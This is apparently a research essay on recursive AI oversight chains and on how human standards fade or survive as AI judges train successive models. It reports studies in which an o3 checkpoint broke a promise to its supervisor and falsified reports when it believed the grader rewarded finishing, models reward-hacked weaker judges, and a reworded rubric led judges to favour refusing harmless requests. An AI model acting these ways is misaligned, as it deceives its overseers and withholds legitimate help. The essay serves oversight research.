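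A second experiment involved a bias the models already had, a preference for acronyms that are common words. Each round, a model saw acronyms from the previous round and invented 20 new ones. In one set of chains, the share of common words rose from 20 percent to about 94 percent. When the researchers passed only uncommon ones to the next round, the share was 25 percent.

Ren and colleagues' last experiment is the closest to an oversight chain. They repeatedly trained Meta's Llama 2 on its own answers, which an AI judge had ranked by helpfulness, and the answers got longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, although a very strong demand for brevity made the answers much less helpful. Developers can therefore restrain a bias they know about, but Ren and colleagues point out that chains will also amplify biases nobody has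 noticed.

### Ten generations of retraining

The most thorough test so far is Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. "Model collapse" is the gradual deterioration of models that learn from their own outputs. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, for ten generations. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Only the text passed from one generation to the next, so each learner began with the same prior, as in the theorem. The researchers repeated each condition five times.

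Some features of the language changed steadily. In Llama 2's English, the share of regular forms in a test set of verbs rose from 0.62 to 0.87, as forms like "wringed" replaced forms like "wrung". The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32 percent of their original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent.

*Compositionality*, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The rise might have happened because the first few generations cleaned up messy human text. To test this, Guo and colleagues started another chain on artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. Its compositionality began at 0.52, reached 0.54 in the third generation, and then fell to 0.33.

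Comparing these two chains is more informative about dilution than looking at either alone, because they use the same model but start from different text. The gap between their scores was 0.11 at the start, 0.07 after three generations and 0.02 after ten, less than a fifth of its original size. It shrank while each chain's score rose and then fell. This is only one measure of grammar, and two chains could reach the same score with quite different language. It also does not directly measure standards of conduct. Still, the shrinking gap is what one would expect if the influence of the starting text fades over generations.

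Guo and colleagues also tried keeping only 70 percent of the passages in each generation. Choosing them at random made no clear difference. When a larger model chose the passages that did best on tests of comprehension, consistency and summarising, compositionality was still 0.48 at the tenth generation. No person took part in the selection, so a constant outside test can preserve a property without new human judgment, at least if the test happens to reward that property. (People can help too. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, found that artificial languages came out more human-like when people and models developed them together than when models did so alone.)

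Guo and colleagues describe the link to the theorem as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. That seems right, because nobody has shown when ordinary training amounts to sampling from a posterior.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Griffiths and Kalish also analysed learners that always adopt the most likely standard instead of sampling one. This matters for AI because, as they note, one can interpret the usual way of training neural networks as a version of this strategy.

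With the same numbers as before, such an overseer copies the verdict it sees, because a prior of 0.8 for the default can't outweigh a verdict that is 90 percent reliable. The retention rate rises from 0.53 to 0.8, and the chain ends up holding the human standard half the time instead of a fifth of the time. Human influence lasts a few levels longer, but it still falls to 11 percent after ten levels.

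Small changes can make this kind of learner much worse. If the prior for the human standard is below 0.1, one verdict can't overcome it, and human influence disappears at the first level. If half of the examples are uncontested, the learner chooses the default every time it sees one, and the chain ends on the human standard only 8 percent of the time, well below the prior. Ren and colleagues derive a more extreme result, in which the learners in such a chain become certain of one standard at a peak of the prior. That can't be true of every such chain, because the learners in Griffiths and Kalish's two-language case keep switching forever.

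Real chains probably also contain models with different priors. *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule* (Ferdinand and Zuidema, 2009) examines how the outcome depends on learners' individual biases and the social structure around them. *When extremists win* covers chains of learners who differ from one another.

The example with two standards suggests why extremists, meaning overseers with very strong defaults, might dominate a mixed chain. An overseer with no preference between the standards has a retention rate of 0.64, while one that gives the human standard a prior of 0.01 has a rate of 0.07. The human influence left at the end of the chain is the product of the rates at all its levels, so a single overseer of the second kind would remove 93 percent of the human influence that reached it, however much the others retained.

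Strong priors also have a disproportionate effect on where the chain ends up. Suppose half of the overseers give the human standard a prior of 0.6 and the other half a prior of 0.01, in random order. The average is about 0.3, but a long chain holds the human standard only 18 percent of the time. Mixing models therefore changes what the chain converges to but doesn't stop it from forgetting its starting point.

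A larger sample makes much more difference. Three independent verdicts per level instead of one raise *r* from 0.53 to 0.87, which leaves 24 percent of the human influence after ten levels. Ten verdicts raise *r* to 0.998, which leaves 98 percent after ten levels, 79 percent after 100 and 9 percent after 1,000. In Griffiths and Kalish's simulations, too, more data slows the forgetting but doesn't change the limit. The limit may hardly matter to a developer whose chain has five or ten levels.

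### Samples that grow with the chain

Chazelle and Wang asked whether a chain could avoid the limit altogether. They kept the Bayesian learners and the shared prior, but let each level pass on slightly more examples than the one before. They proved that a chain will keep its starting point indefinitely if the learner at level *t* sees

m = (4 / d²) × ln(n × t / (f × p))

examples. Here *n* is the number of possible standards, *p* is the prior probability of the one people chose, and *f* is the risk of losing it that the developer will accept. The distance *d* describes how easily examples tell that standard apart from its nearest rival, from 0 if they never do to 1 if a single example always does.

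In the example with two standards, d² is 0.64. To keep the human standard with a probability of at least 90 percent at every level, a chain needs 29 examples at level 1, 44 at level 10, 58 at level 100 and 72 at level 1,000. The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the level number, so each tenfold increase in level adds about 14 examples.

With a fixed sample, every level has the same small chance of losing the standard, so over enough levels a loss becomes almost certain. If the sample grows with each level, that chance shrinks, and it can shrink fast enough that the total chance of a loss stays below *f* even in an endless chain.

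More examples per level can therefore prevent the loss of human influence without new human input. Models write the examples, so adding more takes computing time, not human labour. The number needed is also not very sensitive to the prior. If the models gave the human standard a prior of one in a thousand instead of one in five, the first level would need 62 examples instead of 29. If nine in ten examples were uncontested, every level would need about eight times as many, which is still feasible.

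The theorem covers a finite list of distinct standards, such as "add a caveat" and "leave it out". Standards that vary continuously, such as exactly how cautious to be, are harder to preserve. Chazelle and Wang analysed a model of these in which it is enough for the sample to grow roughly in proportion to the level number. Letting each learner pick its teacher at random brought the growth in sample size back down to roughly logarithmic.

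A bigger problem is that the theorem treats the errors in the examples as independent, so that a large sample averages them out. Guo and colleagues passed on 50,000 passages per generation, and most of the difference between their starting texts still disappeared within ten generations. Sample size mattered somewhat, since compositionality peaked earlier when they cut it to 5,000. But their models also wrote with settings that favoured likely words and excluded the least likely ones, which trims rare forms at every generation regardless of sample size.

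The same could happen to verdicts. If an overseer misreads the caveat rule in the same way every time, a model trained on a thousand of its verdicts will learn the misreading more reliably than one trained on ten. The risk therefore depends heavily on how consistently real AI judges depart from the standards people give them.

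## What AI overseers add of their own

When an AI judge compares three answers two at a time, it sometimes prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) reports such cycles in 5 to 9 percent of evaluations by leading models and attributes them mainly to random error. Asking the judge several times reduces random error, but it does not remove a *lean*, which is a departure from the human standard that goes the same way each time and gives the models influence over contested cases.

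Developers can cancel some biases quite easily. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, showed pairs of answers to AI judges from four families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download), then showed them the same pairs in reverse order. In 55.4 percent of cases the judge picked a different winner the second time, largely because the judges tended to favour whichever answer came first. Averaging the results from the two orders cancels this preference. Biases about content are harder to correct because nobody may have noticed them.

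### Gaps in the written standard

An AI judge usually works from a *rubric*, a written description of what makes one answer better than another. Developers often revise rubrics, and they typically accept a new version if the judge still agrees with human labels on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this check is enough.

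The researchers' main judge was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model. They paired up datasets of human preferences, making two pairs about helpfulness and two about harmlessness. One dataset in each pair was the benchmark, and the other represented cases the judge would be given later. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, reworded the rubric, and the researchers searched for rewordings that kept the judge's agreement with people on the benchmark but lowered it on the other dataset. They also tried rewording the rubric with the sole aim of doing well on the benchmark, which is closer to what an honest developer would do.

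| Pair of datasets | Benchmark: original rubric | Benchmark: hostile rewording | Elsewhere: original rubric | Elsewhere: honest rewording | Elsewhere: hostile rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real (helpfulness) | 72.8% | 73.2% | 61.9% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| Ultra-Creative (helpfulness) | 72.8% | 72.1% | 59.1% | 58.2% | 54.5% |
| SafeRLHF-RMB (harmlessness) | 68.6% | 70.6% | 82.6% | 85.0% | 54.7% |
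| Anthropic-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 67.4% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 65.1% | 62.7% |

The hostile rewordings barely changed agreement on the benchmark but lowered it elsewhere by 4.6 to 27.9 percentage points. Honest rewording did much less damage and in one case helped, so the large drops are not typical, though they show how much a benchmark check can miss.

Reading the rubrics wouldn't have exposed the problem, because in blind comparisons both AI evaluators and people preferred the hostile versions to the originals. One hostile version treated not engaging as the safest choice, which sounds prudent but led the judge to favour refusing harmless requests. The effect appeared in more than one model. In the worst case, the same rubric cut the agreement of a Gemma judge from 82.2 to 60.5 percent and that of DeepSeek-V3 from 73.1 to 54.3 percent.

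Ding and colleagues then trained other models on the verdicts. On datasets outside the benchmark, an independent AI judge preferred a Llama model trained with the original rubric to one trained with the hostile rubric about 60 percent of the time. Adding benchmark cases to the training data didn't reliably help.

Whether this counts as model influence depends on who rewords the judge's instructions. Only the instructions changed, so a person who chose the wording and knew its effects would have had a great deal of influence. But the human labels on the benchmark fitted both versions about equally well, so a model's choice of words, not the labels, decided the other cases. Developers who let models refine their rubrics therefore give those models some influence over contested cases, even if people approve every version.

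Checking the rubric against a second benchmark recovered some of the lost agreement in three of the four settings, but none of the 27.9-point loss. A majority vote of three judges recovered only 0.1 to 3.7 points. Voting works well when judges make different mistakes, but these judges seem to have made the same ones.

### Shared errors and self-preference

Suppose *n* judges vote on the same cases, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they always err together. Their votes contain about as much information as those of

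n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which they had made from five open-weight models with two styles of prompt each. By the formula, these ten count as 3.5. For three leading commercial models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) the correlation was 0.56, so the three count as 1.4. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. As *n* grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, and with a correlation of 0.56 even an endless supply of judges would be worth fewer than two.

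Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if the judges were independent. Together they were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Human annotators' errors were also correlated, but less so, giving between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes depending on the dataset.

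Some of this correlation may come from mislabeled cases. If the human label on a case is wrong, every good judge will disagree with it, and the judges will seem to share an error. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10 percent of the labels hardly changed the correlation among their ten open-weight judges. But the commercial models made far fewer errors on the main benchmark, so a few bad labels could affect their correlation more.

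Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that the errors AI judges share favour models that resemble the judge. Such errors can harm an oversight chain in a way that randomly scattered errors would not. The researchers measured resemblance by comparing how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. If they do so on 91 percent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

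Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions, once as multiple choice and once with free answers. They used the multiple-choice results to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to nine judge models, which then graded the free answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen 41 percent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. Some of this is probably due to shared errors, since a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer correct.

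Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that the problem won't fade as judges improve.

A judge's preference for its own model family is hard to measure, because it may pick that family's answers often only because they are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the candidate fixed and compared the support its answers won from judges of its own family with the support they won from judges of the other three. Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Yi all did better with their own family's judges, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. Adding blind human ratings of the answers to the analysis didn't reduce the effect. Familiarity seems to explain much of it. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, as text from other families, and allowing for this cut the measured preference by 61 percent.

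Not all judges favor their own model family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama judges favored their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge scored its own family 2.8 points lower than the other judges did. Using an auditor from another family is a sensible precaution, though *Chain-of-Models* (2026) found that the best choice of auditor depends on the bias.

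These leans go in a consistent direction, so in a training chain they would raise model influence. The swap test might not detect this. If a developer replaced GPT with Claude and both had the same lean, few verdicts would change, and model influence would look low. Human influence would also be low, because neither model would be following people on those cases. Measuring model influence therefore requires models with different dispositions, and the correlations above suggest that leading models from different companies may be too similar.

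The main evidence that AI overseers add little of their own is that AI judges and people agree on most ordinary cases. The three commercial models in Hossain and colleagues' study were 91 to 93 percent accurate on the main benchmark. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), people showed no significant preference between models trained on AI feedback and those trained on human feedback, for either summarising or helpful conversation.

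This is good news for ordinary cases, but models could still have a lot of influence at 92 percent agreement. If 15 in every 100 cases were contested, a judge could reach 92 percent while following its own default in 8 of those 15. Agreement also fell on harder cases. On a dataset of human preferences about safety, the three commercial models were only 71 percent accurate on average, the correlation between their errors was 0.60, and a majority vote did slightly worse than the average judge.

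### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Checking training data for bad verdicts can miss a bias, because one model can pass a preference to another through data that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues found a case of this, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard anything other than numbers and train a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats much more often than before, though none of this training data mentions an animal.

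Nief and colleagues argued that the effect is fragile. They trained Qwen students with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on whose size the researcher chooses. When the teacher favored wolves, the share of students' answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent with a medium-sized add-on, but only to 22.0 percent with one eight times larger. Training the whole model removed the effect, and changing the instructions mostly removed it. When the student's standard opening instruction was present in training but missing from the test, the student named wolves only 12.9 percent of the time.

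Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree in part in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They got the effect when training the whole of Pythia-160M, a very small model. It exists in several versions that differ only in random starting values, the order of training data or both, so the researchers could test what a teacher and student need to have in common. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

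| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting values, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting values, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can occur without a match on anything on the list, but it is much stronger between copies of the same model. Larger models show roughly the same pattern. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data named cats in 57 to 80 percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between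 Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

The trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes come to prefer something similar to what the teacher preferred rather than the same thing.

The risk to an oversight chain is probably greatest when a developer builds the judge and the next model from the same base. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the closest to oversight, the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher graded it word by word by giving its own probabilities for the next word. The preference passed to the student with less training than in the number experiment. But much of the preference was visible in the teacher's grades, which gave high probabilities to the animal's name. When the researchers removed animal names from the grading, the transfer fell sharply,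 though not to zero.

Subliminal learning is systematic, so it could raise model influence even if people had approved every item of the training data. It is unclear whether it does so in real oversight. A choice between two answers contains far less information than a million lists of numbers or a full set of word probabilities, and these experiments didn't test whether a trait can pass through such choices alone. They also mostly concerned favourite animals, and a standard such as "leave out the caveat" might be easier or harder to transfer.

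### Pleasing the grader

When the grader rewards what developers intend, a model that does what they intend behaves identically to one that only seeks a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed.

Researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, and trained two copies of a model on different versions of them. In the first version, the automated grader rewarded a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite style. The second version reversed these preferences. The styles were trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better. If each copy wrote in the style its grader rewarded, then the grader's preference influenced the model more than the users' preference did.

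Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party. They then applied it to four *checkpoints* (versions saved at different points in training) of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, from a run that included no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. Its choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little.

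They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
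|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a 16-point difference early in training and a 78-point difference later. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

In an oversight chain, a model that seeks its grader's approval will closely reproduce the grader's verdicts, which preserves whatever the grader took from people but also the grader's own leanings. The model may also disregard what people say directly, which matters for the proposal to give every level the original constitution. The late checkpoint had read that leadership insisted on honesty, but it usually broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. For models like this, written principles probably count for little where they conflict with what the AI judge rewards. Models would have more influence on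 contested cases, and most of that influence would come from the judge.

The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the rise was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. The effect of safety training is unknown. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, so its mostly honest behaviour came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty. Encouragingly, a grader that reliably enforced the human standard might get good behaviour from such a model, at least while the model thought it was being graded.

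Developers can also make a judge harder to exploit. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a weaker model to judge a stronger one, as a developer would if it used each generation to train the next. The stronger model soon overtook the judge, which let it earn high scores with bad answers. Training it to argue both sides of a debate in front of the judge reduced this exploitation and raised its best accuracy. Accuracy presupposes a right answer, though, so the result is little evidence about cases where people disagree on what that answer is.

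### No measurement over several levels

The studies described so far track a bias across one or two levels of an oversight chain. No published experiment appears to have measured human influence across three or more.

The closest study is probably *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which finds that traits from eight teacher models decay slowly over successive generations of students. But those traits came from the models, and nobody compared the outcome with what would have happened if people had wanted something different. Similarly, Guo and colleagues retrained models for ten generations and measured grammar, while *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed news articles through repeated translation and found that longer chains distorted them more.

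Other work covers several levels of oversight but addresses a different question. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had people and models write critiques of critiques to test whether judging gets easier at each level. Engels and colleagues used single-step games to calculate the success of long chains. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) simulates populations of models that reproduce according to how well they do on alignment tests. This is informative about selection, but the simulation includes no human standard that could have been different.

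The missing experiment wouldn't need new methods. Ding and colleagues have already turned a rubric into an AI judge and used the judge's verdicts to train a model. Someone could run the swap test on a longer version of this chain. Two groups of people who disagree would each write a rubric, and in each version the trained model would become the judge for the next round, three or four times. Comparing the two versions' verdicts at every level would give the retention rate. Ding and colleagues' figures can't give this rate because they measure agreement with people at the first step and win rates between models at the second.

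For now, nobody knows the retention rate of a real oversight chain.

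## What human spot checks can and cannot settle

Developers can find out whether a chain's verdicts still match human judgment by having people spot-check the last overseer's verdicts. This works the same way after two levels or twenty, and developers don't need to know the chain's retention rate to do it.

Human spot checks can measure how often AI verdicts differ from human ones. Developers can also use them to move the verdicts, or the rewards that train the next model, towards what people would have decided. Measuring alone gives people no influence. If a developer learns that an AI judge disagrees with people on 5 percent of cases but changes nothing, the chain's verdicts stay the same.

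### Measuring how often judges depart from people

Suppose people check *n* randomly chosen verdicts and agree with every one. If the judge really departs from them on a share *x* of all cases, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − x)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *x* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives x ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean checks, the judge could still disagree with people on 1 percent of cases, or 10,000 decisions in a million. The bound depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the number of decisions, so 300 checks are about as informative for a billion decisions as for a million.

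Spot checks will usually find some of the decisions where an AI judge departs from human judgment. Suppose a judge makes a million decisions and departs from human judgment on 5 percent of them. If people check 1,000 at random, they will find about 50 departures. The margin of error for the estimated rate is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes.

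The sample measures human influence less precisely, because only contested cases bear on it. If 15 percent of the decisions are contested and all the departures fall among them, the judge follows its own default in a third of the contested cases. The sample contains only about 150 contested cases, so the margin of error grows to 7.5 points. The developer also has to identify the contested cases by running the underlying model on the sampled decisions without the human standard, but this takes no human time.

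The sample is nearly useless for rare kinds of case. A kind that occurs once in 10,000 decisions occurs about 100 times in a million, and people who check 1,000 of those decisions have about a 90 percent chance of seeing none. The judge could get all 100 wrong, and its overall error rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. People would have to check about 30,000 decisions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such case.

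Even so, auditing a sample can reveal failures that other statistics hide. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a panel of AI judges at Meta that assessed conversations between customers and merchants' chatbots. It was meant, among other things, to flag conversations that went wrong because the chatbot lacked an ability, rather than a fact the merchant hadn't supplied. Luo and Gao scored the panel by the share of real failures it flagged minus the share of other conversations it flagged by mistake, so 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than guessing.

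The panel had been in production for over a year, and its components' individual statistics looked acceptable. At its first audit against independently reviewed human labels, it scored −0.022. It scored 0.22, 0.33 and 0.55 in three later audits, as the company revised the judges and the guidelines and retrained human reviewers. Luo and Gao can't say which change helped most, and some of the human labels also needed correction. But the first audit exposed a failure that nobody had noticed, and the verdicts improved only after people acted on the audit results.

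### Many AI scores and a few human ones

Human checks and AI scores can also work together in a single estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to do this without assuming anything about the accuracy of the AI. In its simplest form, the method takes the AI judge's average score and corrects it by the average error that people find:

estimate = (average of J over the unchecked cases) + (average of H − J over the checked cases).

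*J* is the judge's score for a case and *H* is the human score. Suppose a judge approves 90 percent of a million answers. People check 1,000 of them, and on these the judge's approval rate is 4 percentage points higher than theirs. The corrected estimate is that people would approve 86 percent of the million.

If the judge and the people disagree on 5 percent of cases, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 points for the 1,000 human scores alone. Without the judge, people would have to check about 2,500 answers to get the same margin.

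Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that AI scores reduce the need for human labels much less when the model under evaluation is as good as its judge. Suppose a model gives good answers 95 percent of the time and the judge assesses 95 percent of its answers correctly. The judge's mistakes are then as common as the model's, so measuring the judge's error takes about as many human checks as measuring the model's quality directly. Weighting the human labels and AI scores well still helps a little. But when the judge agrees with people no more often than the model answers well, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels by more than half, however many AI scores it uses.

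The reason is the correlation between human and AI scores, ρ. The AI scores can make each human label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, and Dorner and colleagues showed that ρ² can't exceed one half under this condition. A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. In the example, a judge that approved every answer would also agree with people 95 percent of the time but would save no labels.

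Dorner and colleagues then calculated the best possible saving on two benchmarks, one of multiple-choice questions and one of conversations. With yes-or-no scores, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. They also showed that uncorrected scores can reverse a ranking. If several models correctly answer every question the judge would, plus some it would not, a yes-or-no judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, and the best model ranks last.

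This limit matters for plans in which each generation of models oversees a stronger one. The one important exception is that judging an answer may be easier than producing it. According to Dorner and colleagues, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could, at best, reduce the number of human labels needed to a quarter.

Later work has made the savings easier to predict. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared pairs of machine translation systems. They found that when automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. A correlation of 0.63 saves about 40 percent of the labels. A correlation of −0.63 saves just as much, because evaluators can tell from the human labels that the automatic score points the wrong way.

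*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that if ρ² is 0.7, a developer can match the precision of 200 human reviews with 100 human reviews and 400 AI ratings, or with 65 human reviews and 2,000 AI ratings. However many AI ratings are added, the developer still needs at least 60 human reviews. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that correcting a judge's bias requires human-labelled data, and that a corrected judge beats human labels alone under only some conditions.

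In practice, AI scores have only modestly reduced the number of human checks needed, and they can't replace those checks. In the earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, adding AI scores to a set of human labels rarely made it as informative as a set more than 1.5 times its size, and never as informative as one twice its size.

### How a few checks can steer the average

Kim's estimator, which comes from the statistics of missing data, can also be written as a score for each case:

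S = J + (C/p)(H − J).

Here *p* is the chance that a person checks the case, and *C* is 1 if a person checks it and 0 otherwise. An unchecked case keeps the judge's score. On a checked case, the gap between the human's score and the judge's is multiplied by 1/*p* to make up for similar cases that nobody checked. Kim proposed the estimator for evaluation, but a developer could in principle use *S* as a training reward.

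Suppose the judge gives the cloud-computing paragraph without a caveat a score of 0.9. A person would give it 0.2, and people check one case in 1,000. If nobody checks the paragraph, its score is 0.9. If somebody does, its score is 0.9 + 1,000 × (0.2 − 0.9), or −699.1. The average over both possibilities is

0.999 × 0.9 + 0.001 × (−699.1) = 0.2,

which is the human score. This is no accident of the numbers. *C* equals 1 with probability *p*, so C/p is 1 on average, and the average of *S* is J + (H − J), or *H*. The result holds for any judge, however bad, and for any *p* above zero.

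In the swap test, replacing these people with others who would give the paragraph 0.8 changes its average score to 0.8, while replacing the judge doesn't change the average. The average reward therefore depends entirely on the people and not on the models, although people see only one case in 1,000. The length of the chain makes no difference, because even if ten levels of training have left nothing of the human standard in *J*, the correction restores it, as long as people check the verdicts of the last level.

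The price is noise. The checks add a variance of

((1 − p)/p)(H − J)²

to the score of each case. For the paragraph this is 999 × 0.49, or about 490, which means a standard deviation of 22 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. Where the judge agrees with people, the correction adds no noise. A better judge therefore makes steering cheaper without changing the standard that the average follows.

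Noise of this size averages out only over many similar cases. If the judge and the people disagree completely about a kind of case, with one scoring it 1 and the other 0, the standard deviation of the average score for that kind is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of checks. With 1,000 checks on a million decisions, a kind that makes up a tenth of the decisions gets about 100 checks, and the standard deviation is 0.1, small enough that people would clearly be setting the standard for those cases.

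The formula is still correct but almost useless for a kind of case that occurs once in 10,000 decisions. Nine times in ten, nobody checks any of the 100 cases, and the judge's scores stand. If somebody does check one, its correction counts 1,000 times, which is ten times the correction that the 100 cases needed in total. The average is right over many training runs, but a developer usually has just one. Human judgment can therefore decide common kinds of case even when people check only a tiny fraction of decisions, while models still decide the rare ones.

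The effect of multiplying by 1/p is also easy to lose. If a developer replaced the judge's score with the human one on checked cases, the average would be J + p(H − J), and the human score would have a weight of only 0.1 percent. Capping extreme rewards to keep training stable would have nearly the same effect. If the developer limited scores to the range 0 to 1, the −699.1 would become 0, and the paragraph's average score would be 0.899.

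Even without a cap, the argument concerns only the average reward and rests on algebra rather than a training experiment. A model may learn poorly from rewards this noisy. The correction is also of little use in a review chain, because the judge still decides 999 cases in 1,000, and correcting the average does not undo an action the judge wrongly allowed.

### Counterfactual oversight

Paul Christiano, who helped propose iterated amplification, had earlier suggested that rare human checks could shape all of a system's decisions. In *human in the counterfactual loop*, he describes a system that tosses a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback, with perhaps a 0.001 percent chance of consulting a person. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction.

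At this rate, people are consulted about ten times per million decisions. They can take their time, because their feedback may arrive long after the decision. Christiano imagines one person overseeing a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day. He would keep the rate above zero because people who are never consulted may forget what they are supposed to do, and because the predictor needs some data about them. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, the summary of a $50,000 grant to Christiano, describes the aim as behaviour shaped by what a human operator would have done if involved.

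In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano presents the idea as a small change to ordinary machine learning. Developers usually train a system on labelled examples and then release it, and it may fail if later cases differ from those examples. Under counterfactual oversight, people keep labelling a random subset of the system's real decisions, and the system keeps learning from the labels. Because any decision might become a training example, the training cases can't differ systematically from the rest.

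In Christiano's proposal, the prediction governs every unchecked decision, so a poor predictor leads to poor decisions. The corrected score still matches human judgment on average when the judge is poor, but it becomes very noisy. Developers could combine the two methods by using the predictor as the judge, which keeps the noise low where it predicts well. This leaves open whether an accurate prediction would make the checks unnecessary.

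### What the checks depend on

These results hold only if cases are selected at random and every case has a known, nonzero chance of being checked. If the checkers never see conversations in languages they can't read, the judge alone decides those conversations, and no weighting can fix this.

The chance of a human check needn't be the same for every case. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 cases, where the judge predicts human ratings well in one (ρ² of 0.8) and badly in the other (0.3). The plan needing the fewest checks covers 6.5 percent of the first group and 12.1 percent of the second, 94 cases in all. A developer who can recognise a rare but important kind of case can have people check every instance. In the running example, this would take only 100 extra checks. But these cases have to be found among a million, and if an AI system does that, its mistakes affect which of them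 people see.

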